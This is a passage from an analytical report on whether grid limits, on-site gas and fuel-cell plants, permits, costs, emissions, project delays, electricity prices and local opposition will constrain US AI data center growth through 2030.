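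Ember's 3% may be too low for the United States, which has a large share of the world's AI data centers. Training can in principle be postponed, and Smith and colleagues' assumptions imply that it will account for about 12% of US data centers' electricity use in 2030, including cooling. Some inference, such as processing documents overnight, can also be postponed. There is little public data on how data centers operate, and Ember's *Data centres for grids* relies on assumptions from earlier studies. But even if the share were several times higher, it would fall far short of the complete shutdown that the Duke calculation requires.

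The two results are compatible because a data center can keep its computers running without grid power for a few hours by switching to batteries or its own generators. Ember sees more potential in this than in shifting computing work. The spare capacity then depends on how much of this equipment companies install and how often regulators let them run it. Ostrovsky cautions that data centers would already be cutting their demand at peak times if it were easy.

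Operators have a strong financial reason to try, because a company loses far less by giving up 22 hours of computing a year than by waiting an extra year for a connection. Texas has also shown that a grid operator can make the arrangement compulsory for new customers, who can then either pause their work or pay for backup power.

### Limits on power lines

CFR, a foreign policy think tank, reported that the Duke study found roughly 100 GW could connect soon without new power plants or upgrades to power lines. The study does not support the claim about power lines, because the Duke researchers did not model the lines' limits. A region may have enough power in total while the substation nearest to a planned data center is already full.

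Transmission lines between regions often can't carry much power. PJM can import power equal to less than 2% of its own generating capacity, according to NERC, so surplus power in the Southeast would do little to relieve a shortage there. Bottlenecks also exist within regions. MISO has had trouble moving power between its northern and southern halves, and PJM reported that late transmission upgrades had significantly affected how much power Dominion's territory in Virginia can import.

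NERC counted 41,000 miles of high-voltage lines planned or under construction for the next ten years, up from 28,000 a year earlier. Most of the increase is still in the planning stage, and only about 4% of the projects would link neighboring systems. At least 390 of nearly 900 transmission projects were behind schedule, often because of permitting.

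## Power plants built for data centers

Howden projects that data centers will need about 110 GW from outside the grid in 2030. They now have a little under 4 GW. In *Bypassing the Grid*, a Cleanview study, Thomas counted on-site plants using air permits, company filings and satellite images, and found about 2 GW running at four sites in June. By October operating capacity had nearly doubled, he reported in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (2026), and was already above the 2.8 to 3.2 GW he had expected by the end of the year. Some of the increase may come from plants he had missed in the earlier count, since one of the largest, at Novva's data center in West Jordan, Utah, started up with almost no press coverage.

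In the SemiAnalysis article *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) expect on-site plants to power about 3 GW of US computing equipment by the end of 2026. Their count is broadly consistent with the previous one, and is lower partly because it leaves out cooling and spare generators.

### Two sites in operation

The largest on-site plants belong to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and power its Colossus data centers in Memphis. In June 2024 xAI brought in gas generators on trailers, and by early September the first AI chips were running, about four months after work on the site began. Colossus 1 and 2 now have 1,498 MW of gas turbines. Dozens of these turbines are 35 MW units that GE Vernova builds from a ship's engine and says it can install in 14 days. The chips' power demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second,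 which wears out turbine shafts, so xAI added 150 MW of batteries to absorb the swings.

The developer Crusoe built a power plant in Abilene, Texas, for OpenAI's first Stargate campus. It ordered ten small turbines in December 2024 and completed the 360 MW plant in January 2026. Crusoe has since ordered 19 more turbines. The turbines are meant to power the campus until its full grid connection is ready and then serve as backup. Plants that become backup before 2030 will still count as on-site capacity, but they will supply little of the power that data centers use.

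On-site capacity would have to more than double every year to reach 110 GW by the end of 2030, since four doublings from Holbrook and colleagues' 3 GW would give only 48 GW. They expect several years of growth above 100%. Thomas expects capacity at the end of 2027 to be between 5 GW, if permit delays are common, and 13 GW, if every project with a signed tenant stays on schedule.

### Announced plants

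Developers have announced more than enough plants to supply Howden's 110 GW. S&P Global (2026) put the project pipeline at 180 GW in June, but its analysts expected only about 50 GW of that within five years. That is less than half of the 110 GW, and the five years end in mid-2031, after Howden's 2030 date.

BloombergNEF counts only gas plants. Its US total rose from 124 GW in July to 165 GW in November, one and a half times Howden's figure, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). The firm does not treat the total as a forecast. In July it could find a target date for only 56% of the capacity, about 69 GW.

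Other counts differ in scope. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Data Centers Turning to Off-Grid Gas Plants* (2026) gives 115 GW for October. Martos (2026), in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, found 189 GW in August, including 16.9 GW under construction. Her organization, Global Energy Monitor, also counts off-site plants that mainly serve data centers. By Thomas's narrower count, only about 1.1 GW of on-site generation was under construction in June. This had roughly quadrupled by October, bringing the total running or under construction to about 8 GW.

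Announcing a power plant is easy, so an announcement is weak evidence that the plant will be built. Even a permit may require little more than an application. The applicant for a proposed 560 MW fuel cell plant in Texas paid $900 and received authorization within four weeks. At Nexus Hubbard, another Texas campus, the permit application covers 5,230 MW of generators, but the gas contract covers only about 750 MW. More than half of the data center capacity that Martos tracks has no named manufacturer for its turbines or engines, and nearly a quarter has no start year.

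About 30% of proposed US gas plants have historically reached operation, according to Thomas in Axios, as quoted by Human Progress. At that rate, about 50 GW of BloombergNEF's 165 GW would reach operation, which matches S&P's near-term figure. The match is partly coincidence, because the 30% rate has no deadline and some of those plants would open after 2030.

Equipment orders are better evidence, since manufacturers demand deposits. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding orders for on-site power at AI data centers, including about 20 GW that customers placed in the second quarter of 2026. These orders are the best evidence that on-site power could come close to the level Howden doubts it can reach. But SemiAnalysis sells its order data to investors and suppliers, who have not been able to check it publicly. Some buyers also have no data center for their turbines and hope to resell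 their places in the manufacturers' queues. In one such sale, the buyer paid 16% more than the original price, or 46% more including all costs.

### How much on-site power data centers need

BloombergNEF estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data center demand in one year. If it keeps connecting that much, data centers will need 48 GW of on-site gas by 2035 to reach the firm's forecast of 194 GW.

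The same arithmetic gives a much smaller need for 2030. BloombergNEF expects data centers to grow by 71 GW between the end of 2025 and 2030. The grid would connect 50 GW of this in five years, leaving 21 GW for on-site plants. S&P Global's forecasts imply a similar amount. Its analysts expect on-site power to meet about a quarter of new demand by 2030, which is about 22 GW of the 90 GW of growth in their capacity forecast.

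Howden's 110 GW for on-site plants is five times as high because its figures imply 117 GW of new demand over five years and only 7 or 8 GW more from the grid, which has already connected more than that in a single year. If demand grew as Howden expects but the grid connected 10 GW a year, data centers would need 67 GW from on-site plants.

### What manufacturers can deliver

The kinds of equipment developers can choose from differ mostly in how soon they arrive. The table's last column is a rough estimate. For turbines and engines together, this estimate assumes that 40% to 70% of the roughly 71 GW on order will be running by the end of 2030. The costs are not fully comparable because some cover only the equipment.

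| Technology | Delivery time | Cost per kilowatt | Yearly manufacturing capacity | On-site at US data centers by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | 3 years or more, plus 1 to 2 years to install | about $2,000 | GE Vernova 24 GW by 2028, Siemens Energy 15–16 GW in 2026 (all sizes) | 5–10 GW |
| Small turbines and engines | a few months to 2 years | about $1,000 to $1,400 | INNIO about 10 GW by 2030, Boom 4 GW by 2030 | 25–40 GW |
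| Fuel cells | under a year to 2 years | perhaps $2,900 | Bloom Energy 2 GW from the end of 2026 | 4–8 GW |
| Solar with batteries | no turbine queue | depends on hours of storage | ample | under 1 GW as the main source |
| Small nuclear reactors | 2030 at the earliest | no record yet | no record yet | 0–1 GW |

The total is roughly 35 to 60 GW, or between a third and just over half of Howden's 110 GW. It would easily cover the 21 or 22 GW implied by the BloombergNEF and S&P forecasts, but probably not the 67 GW that Howden's demand figure would require.

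**Large gas turbines** produce around 400 MW each. Utilities usually install them in combined-cycle plants, which use the hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, generating more electricity from the same gas. Utilities have also bought most of the places in the queue for these turbines. According to Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog*, the company expected its orders to stretch into 2029, and its chief executive predicted that by the end of 2026 it would be sold out through 2030. EUCI, an energy training firm, reported from the companies' results in August that Siemens Energy's customers wait about three years and that Mitsubishi's backlog has grown from 23 GW to 32 GW.

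These backlogs include orders from around the world. Siemens Energy expects the world to add 110 to 120 GW of gas turbines a year (S&P Global, *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand*, 2026), so Howden's gap is about as large as one year of the global market. High demand is also attracting suppliers, including the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia, which has returned to the US market (Patel, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*, 2026). But a large turbine ordered now would probably not be running before 2030, and Thomas found only one on-site project that planned to use large turbines.

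**Small turbines and engines** are less efficient, but developers can get them sooner. One West Virginia campus ordered 2 GW of Caterpillar engines in January 2026 for delivery between September 2026 and August 2027. Caterpillar is nearly tripling its output of large engines from the 2024 level. INNIO, which makes Jenbacher engines, plans to raise its output from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to around 10 GW in 2030. If that output rises steadily, INNIO will build about 37 GW from 2026 to 2030 for all its customers, not only data centers. According to Martos, by mid-2026 developers had plans for 45 GW of engines at data centers, more than three times as much as six months earlier.

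Some of these purchases show how scarce the usual equipment is. Crusoe ordered 1.21 GW of turbines for $1.25 billion from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that has never sold a power plant. It also plans to use old Boeing 747 engines in Texas. Nobody has run Caterpillar's engines at the scale of the West Virginia project, and a campus with thousands of small machines needs a lot of maintenance. An engine that runs 8,000 hours a year needs its first major service after about two and a half years.

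**Fuel cells** turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Bloom Energy's account for 3.8 GW, nearly all of the orders. The company makes 1 GW a year and plans to reach 2 GW by the end of 2026, so it could deliver about 8 GW over the following four years if US data centers bought its entire output. The utility AEP paid or committed $2.65 billion for Bloom fuel cells in January. Thomas links this purchase to a 900 MW project in Wyoming, which would put the price at about $2,900 per kilowatt, but the companies have not confirmed this.

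**Solar panels with batteries** avoid gas pipelines and most air permits, but a data center that runs on them day and night needs far more panel capacity than the power it draws. If panels average a quarter of their maximum output, a site that draws a constant 100 MW needs at least 400 MW of them, plus batteries for nights and cloudy days. BloombergNEF says renewables have played an extremely limited role on site because they need more land than gas plants and operators cannot raise their output on demand.

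An off-grid site without spinning machines may also fail to shut off short circuits. When a short circuit occurs, a turbine or engine sends out a surge of five to ten times its normal current, which trips the circuit breakers. Batteries and solar panels can supply at most about twice their normal current, which may be too little to trip them. For now, batteries mostly support gas plants. Meta's site in Bowling Green, Ohio, will combine a 350 MW gas plant with batteries that can deliver 339 MW for two hours.

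**Small nuclear reactors** will contribute almost nothing by 2030. The most advanced plan Thomas describes is Meta's deal with the reactor company Oklo for a 1.2 GW campus that might start up around 2030. Nuclear plants have taken 11 to 25 years from planning to operation, compared with six or less for gas, according to 451 Research's *Power scarcity for US data centers requires creative thinking, off-grid solutions* (2025), which GE Vernova commissioned. S&P Global estimates that restarting closed reactors and upgrading existing ones should add about 3 GW by 2030, but mostly to the grid.

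### Cost

S&P Global reports that on-site power costs $160 to $170 per megawatt-hour including spare equipment, at least twice what large customers typically pay for grid power, and that the cost has risen 30% to 50% in two years. For a 1 GW data center running at an average load of 80%, the extra cost is roughly $0.6 billion a year. Thomas estimates that such a site can earn $10 to $12 billion a year by renting out its computers. A developer that avoids a one-year wait for the grid therefore earns enough extra revenue to cover the higher price of power for more than a decade.

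Raising the money is harder. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a complete off-grid plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. Lenders want a signed tenant, tenants want a credible completion date, and the developer can't offer that date until it has paid deposits on the equipment. Amazon and Microsoft can pay for plants themselves, but many of the smaller companies in the project pipeline can't.

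### Gas pipelines and air permits

A pipeline company was due to supply gas by August 15, 2026 to Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico that Oracle plans to run for OpenAI, but regulators had not approved a pipeline route by that date. The company now promises gas by February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect the gas in April or May, and full power of 2.45 GW only in mid-2028.

The permit trouble began with nitrogen oxides, which cause smog. Federal rules require a full review, which can take years, for a simple gas turbine plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant in a year of constant running. With good emission controls, a plant reaches that limit at about 260 MW. In Dallas and Houston, where the air fails the federal ozone standard, the limit is 25 tons, or about 26 MW by the same calculation.

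Jupiter's developers applied to build two plants that would each emit just under 250 tons. One could have emitted 521 tons, but they promised to limit its operation to keep emissions at 248.9 tons. After 7,155 public comments, they withdrew both applications in April and switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. In August, the state's supreme court suspended the new permit proceeding. If the campus opens in 2028 instead of 2027, it will still count toward capacity in 2030, but a similar delay to a project planned for 2030 would push it past Howden's date.

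Developers look for places with fewer obstacles. Texas lets them build gas lines within the state without federal approval of the route, and it has more than a third of the plants that BloombergNEF tracks. For Colossus 2, xAI put the data center in Tennessee and the power plant just across the border in Mississippi. Mississippi let the company run "temporary" turbines for up to a year without an air permit, and opponents are challenging that decision in federal court.

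### Spare units and workers

An off-grid data center can't draw on a utility when a generator fails, so it needs more generators than its load requires. The cloud company Nebius ordered 328 MW of fuel cells to get a guaranteed 250 MW. If every site needed the same proportion of spare capacity, developers would have to install 144 GW to supply Howden's 110 GW, and S&P's 50 GW would deliver only about 38 GW. Holbrook and colleagues have, however, seen projects plan for only 99% to 99.9% availability until they connect to the grid. At 99%, a site is without full power for 88 hours a year.

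Analysts disagree about how much interruptions matter for AI. Thomas writes that a company training a model can save its progress and resume after an interruption, while a 451 Research analyst said in an S&P Global webinar that companies generally have to start again. Thomas's account is closer to usual practice, since developers of large models save their work regularly, but any interruption still leaves expensive chips idle.

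A shortage of skilled workers is another limit. Tim Hade of the energy company Voltus said there are not enough people who can do the electrical work for a large off-grid plant, Latitude Media reported in July. Engines make the shortage worse because they require the same electricians as the data center next to them. Fuel cells and factory-built equipment need fewer workers on site.

### Emissions

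On-site gas plants could add considerably to US carbon emissions. Bloomberg journalists calculated that 99 proposed plants totaling 126 GW would emit about 318 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year if they ran at 60% of capacity (Day and Chediak, *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*, 2026). The US power industry emitted 1,485 million tons in 2025. At the same rate, 50 GW of such plants would emit about 126 million tons a year, or 8.5% of the industry's 2025 total.

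In November BloombergNEF estimated that emissions would reach 345 million tons if developers built every announced plant, but described the increase as only 10% of the power industry's emissions. The percentage is probably lower because it subtracts the emissions that the same data centers would cause by using the grid. On-site power is dirtier than grid power partly because small turbines burn more gas per megawatt-hour than the combined-cycle plants developers can't get.

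Higher emissions conflict with a company's climate promises but don't prevent it from building a plant. Two plants in West Texas, for Amazon and Microsoft, could together emit up to 45 million tons a year. Both companies say their climate goals have not changed.

### Rules that require data centers to bring power

Arshad names Delaware, which acted in August 2026, among the states that require data centers to bring their own power. The Trump administration has also encouraged technology companies to do so, according to Down To Earth.

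Such rules do not necessarily lead to on-site power. Under the version BloombergNEF describes, a data center must add new generation to the grid to offset its own demand. The plant may be far away, and its output counts as grid supply, so the rule would raise data centers' share of the grid above Howden's 5% while protecting other customers. BloombergNEF finds that this can speed up grid connections. In many parts of the US, developers can meet the requirement with gas, whereas Ireland requires them to match 80% of their yearly demand with additional renewable energy.

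A deal that lets a data center take over the output of an existing plant adds nothing to the total supply, so Texas reviews some of these deals. Under the two it had approved by May, the data centers must cut their use or switch to backup power in an emergency, and the plants must return their full output to the grid within 30 minutes.

Other states try to make building easier. In 2025, Ohio created a 45-day approval process for on-site plants, with no public hearing. This removes one source of delay, but developers in Ohio still have to wait for turbines, as developers elsewhere do.

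## Delays, prices and opposition so far

Developers can build a data center in 12 to 18 months, but the grid upgrades needed to supply it reliably often take five to seven years, according to Marsh. If both started on the same day, the finished building would wait 42 to 72 months for full power. The longer wait equals Howden's maximum delay. Marsh says developers can open later or find another source of power, but it doesn't name a finished data center that stood idle.

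Some of the best-known sites generated their own power while they waited for the grid. In Abilene, Crusoe built a gas plant to run OpenAI's campus until the full grid connection was ready. Counting empty buildings would also understate the problem, because developers do much of their waiting before construction starts.

### How long developers wait for the grid

Marsh gives typical ranges without breaking them down by region. The nearest thing to a national measurement is for power plants. Berkeley Lab found that US power projects that opened in 2025 had taken a median of five years from requesting a grid connection to operating commercially (reported in Osmonbekov, 2026, *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*). That figure includes construction and excludes withdrawn projects. Data centers apply separately, but the plants' wait affects them too, because a utility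 can't supply them from a plant that isn't connected yet.

Regional waits are harder to establish. In November BloombergNEF reviewed connection policies in 17 markets and concluded that grid constraints were holding up projects in the US and Europe. It also found that most policies for speeding up connections are too new to assess how long data centers wait under them. Texas has begun to study large requests in groups, but there is no evidence yet that this helps. Ohio's take-or-pay tariff removed more than half of the requests there, which should help the remaining applicants, but the drop in requests doesn't show how long they wait.

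The pressure on utilities varies. In the western US grid, planned data centers make up 10% of demand forecasts on average and as much as 40% in some areas, according to Osmonbekov. That difference suggests waits also vary widely, but it isn't enough to rank regions.

### Late projects and new capacity

The energy data firm Currence tracks 777 planned data center sites of more than 50 MW. It found that over a quarter of the capacity due in 2025 missed its completion date, and that developers quietly postponed another 10% of projects (Patrizio, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, July 2026).

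The same count looked worse for 2026. Developers had scheduled about 16 GW to open during the year, but only about 5 GW was under construction, and the other 11 GW showed no visible progress. Currence expected 30% to 50% of the year's capacity to be late. But if a large site takes at least 12 months to build, none of the 11 GW, which is 69% of the total, could open by December. Currence's estimate makes sense only if it missed some construction or expected some sites to be built unusually fast.

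Currence blames the delays on power constraints, construction bottlenecks and unreliable schedules. Patrizio adds local opposition and the difficulty of finding skilled workers. Neither says how much of the delayed capacity is due to each cause, so it's unclear from the count how many projects would have opened on time with a bigger grid.

Kathryn Burke, who leads US specialty energy and power growth at Marsh, expects even more projects to run late. She told Fortune that about 50% to 60% would miss the one-to-two-year schedules developers hope for. Her figure is a forecast, not a count of late projects, and it measures lateness against developers' hopes. A project whose developer hoped for power in two years would be three years late even if the utility finished a five-year upgrade on time.

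Even if Burke is right, late projects would not necessarily stop growth. If developers planned to expand from 47 GW at the end of 2025 to 118 GW in 2030, as in BloombergNEF's forecast, and 55% of each year's new capacity opened a year late, they would reach about 107 GW in 2030. If the same share opened three years late, they would reach about 90 GW, still growing 14% a year. The calculation is somewhat pessimistic because BloombergNEF's forecast already allows for energy constraints.

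Despite the missed dates, data centers grew more in 2025 than either BloombergNEF or 451 Research had forecast. Forecasters already assume that many developers will be late, so capacity can exceed their predictions even when delays are widespread.

Growth may have slowed in 2026, but the evidence is mixed and too incomplete to establish it. A full count has to wait until the year ends. Operating on-site power nearly doubled between June and October, and the IEA's satellite tracking showed AI factories expanding rapidly around the world until at least the spring. But Currence's 5 GW would be a sharp slowdown compared with the average of about 14 GW of new US capacity a year that BloombergNEF's forecast requires. However, Currence leaves out sites of 50 MW or less, and it may have missed some that opened before July.

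Records from 2025 and 2026 show that many projects take longer than planned, but they can't show whether growth will stop in 2030. A delay keeps a site from adding capacity by Howden's date only if it pushes the site past 2030, as a slip from 2029 to 2031 would but a slip from 2026 to 2028 would not. Forecasting a halt from such delays would require knowing that they were getting longer every year, which two years of partial counts can't establish.

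### Projects stopped by opposition

The best-documented cancellations of 2026 involve local opposition, not a utility's refusal to supply power. Relae, which tracks data center projects, found that community pushback stopped 16 of them in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Local governments denied seven of the 16 and blocked four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

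Other trackers give larger numbers. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter, representing roughly as much planned investment as those in all of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's count for the second quarter. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) has the highest total, based on a survey of public records and financial information.

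| Count | Period in 2026 | Projects included | Number | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | at least 75 | about $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, reported by TechSpot | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae, reported by McLaren | July–September | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap | January to early October | Canceled | not given | more than $260 billion |

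Relae leaves out projects that are only delayed, so the drop from 75 projects to 16 does not mean that opposition faded. For the same reason, it is probably a coincidence that the quarterly amounts add up to $262 billion, almost exactly Heatmap's total.

All of these groups set out to measure opposition, so their counts may miss projects that developers quietly drop because the utility can't serve the site. The counts therefore can't show whether opposition or a lack of power stops more data centers. Some of the recorded causes are also uncertain, since a developer that withdraws may have had trouble with money or power as well as local opposition.

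Arshad cites a Brookings estimate that US investment in the AI buildout would total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or about $1.3 trillion a year. Heatmap's total is about a fifth of that yearly average, which is large even for this industry. The loss of actual construction is probably smaller, because developers announce far more projects than they finish. Some of the canceled projects would have failed anyway, and others may reappear in a different county.

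### Electricity prices and who pays for the grid

Some of the opposition comes from fear of higher electricity bills. The most detailed recent evidence is a study by Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University, published in *Nature Energy* on November 9. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026), the researchers examined electricity demand and grid construction on four large US grids between 2020 and 2025, along with roughly 4,000 open or planned data centers. Yearly transmission investment on those grids rose from $2 billion to $34 billion over the period, and the researchers attribute much of the increase to data centers.

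The growth of data centers caused an estimated $8.25 billion of infrastructure costs in 2025. Data centers paid $3.12 billion of this, or 38%, and most of the remaining $5.13 billion fell on residents. This is partly because utilities often divide the cost of new lines according to past consumption, and a data center that has not opened has none. Costs also cross state borders, so residents of New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Ohio help pay for upgrades linked to data centers in Virginia. The burden is heaviest for rural and lower-income households.

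The study also estimates how much data centers raised wholesale electricity prices in 2025:

| Area | Effect on wholesale prices |
|---|---|
| Southern San Francisco Bay Area | nearly 20% |
| Dallas–Fort Worth | nearly 17% |
| Virginia | 15% |
| New York | no clear change |

Household bills rise by less than wholesale prices because wholesale power makes up only about 30% to 50% of a bill, according to Arshad. If a utility passed on all of a 15% wholesale increase, a household would pay 4.5% to 7.5% more.

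Studies of retail prices find smaller effects. Researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania estimate that data centers added between 2020 and 2025 raised prices at the utilities they studied by $5.40 per megawatt-hour for industry and $1.70 for households (Nordqvist, 2026, *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*). A household using 10 megawatt-hours a year would pay $17 more. Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt of the University of Southern California estimate that doubling a utility's data center capacity costs a typical household less than $1 a month. They found no statistically significant effect at investor-owned utilities, which serve 68% of US customers.

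Fortune (2026) reported in July that EPRI found data centers lowered retail electricity costs until at least 2024. This is plausible when a grid has spare capacity, because its lines and plants cost about the same whether they are busy or idle, and a large new customer spreads that cost over more sales. The effect can reverse once the utility has to build more lines or plants for the new customer.

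EPRI's data end in 2024, and the reversal may have begun soon afterwards. US retail prices rose 2.5% faster than inflation in 2025. Storrow's *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate* (2026) describes that year as a possible turning point for some regional grids. In PJM, where auction prices have reached their legal cap, E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) cites changes in market rules and power plant closures as causes alongside data centers.

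The studies conflict less than their headlines suggest because they measure different things. Feng and You calculate who pays for new lines and how wholesale prices respond, while the smaller estimates cover what customers ultimately pay. The estimates do disagree about California, where another wholesale market model that Bot Mutiny describes shows little effect in most of the state. For Virginia, the same model gives a price increase of more than 10% in its middle scenarios, fairly close to the Cornell estimate.

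Higher bills can limit the supply of power because regulators have to approve what utilities build and charge. Marsh reports that regulators are often reluctant to shift capacity or change rates in ways that could raise household bills. According to Marsh, this slows the supply of grid power to data centers. Many regulators have responded by making the data centers pay. E3 counts at least 38 new tariffs for very large customers since 2018, 30 of them from 2025 and 2026.

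AI companies could afford to pay much more. BloombergNEF thinks the most data center capacity the US grid has connected in one year is 10 GW. If regulators had charged the whole $5.13 billion to that much new capacity, the cost would have been about $0.5 billion per gigawatt, roughly a twentieth of the yearly revenue that Thomas estimates for a one-gigawatt site. Fairer tariffs would therefore be unlikely to stop the boom, and they might make it easier for regulators to approve new lines, but they would not remove objections to noise, land use or the data centers themselves.

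### The November votes

On November 3, the day of the US midterm elections, 10 states held a total of 41 local ballot measures on data centers. Voters sided against data centers in 40 of them, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). The measures restricted construction in different ways, so a loss for data centers did not always mean a ban (*Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, Political Wire, 2026). *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, local control and the speed of expansion among voters' concerns. *How Data Center Opponents Won the Election* (Gearino, 2026) places the center of the movement in Ohio, which had made on-site power plants easier to approve only a year earlier.

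Forty defeats out of 41 somewhat overstate national opposition, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized. A summer 2026 survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center gives a better idea of national opinion. It found that 61% of adults, and 70% of those under 30, opposed new data centers in their area. Some of the 61% may not object to a data center several counties away.

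Developers can respond to a local ban by moving, as they do when a utility has no power to offer, but moving becomes harder as restrictions spread. In early 2026, legislators proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting one, according to Data Center Watch. By September, state and local governments were restricting data centers before anyone had proposed a site, according to *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026). New York's governor had launched the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale sites, and Cleveland had approved a temporary pause. Many of these measures are meant to give officials time to write rules, so their effect on capacity in 2030 depends on what those rules allow.

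Opposition also makes on-site power a less dependable substitute for the grid. A gas plant needs its own permits, and the developers of Project Jupiter withdrew two applications after thousands of public comments. Rules that require data centers to supply their own power may satisfy people who worry about electricity bills but not those who object to a gas plant nearby.

A national moratorium could stop new data center construction even if electricity were plentiful. Some incoming Democratic leaders in the House of Representatives have called for one, according to Planetizen, the planning news site that published McLaren's article. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but a moratorium would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber, and the Trump administration wants technology companies to build more power plants for their data centers.
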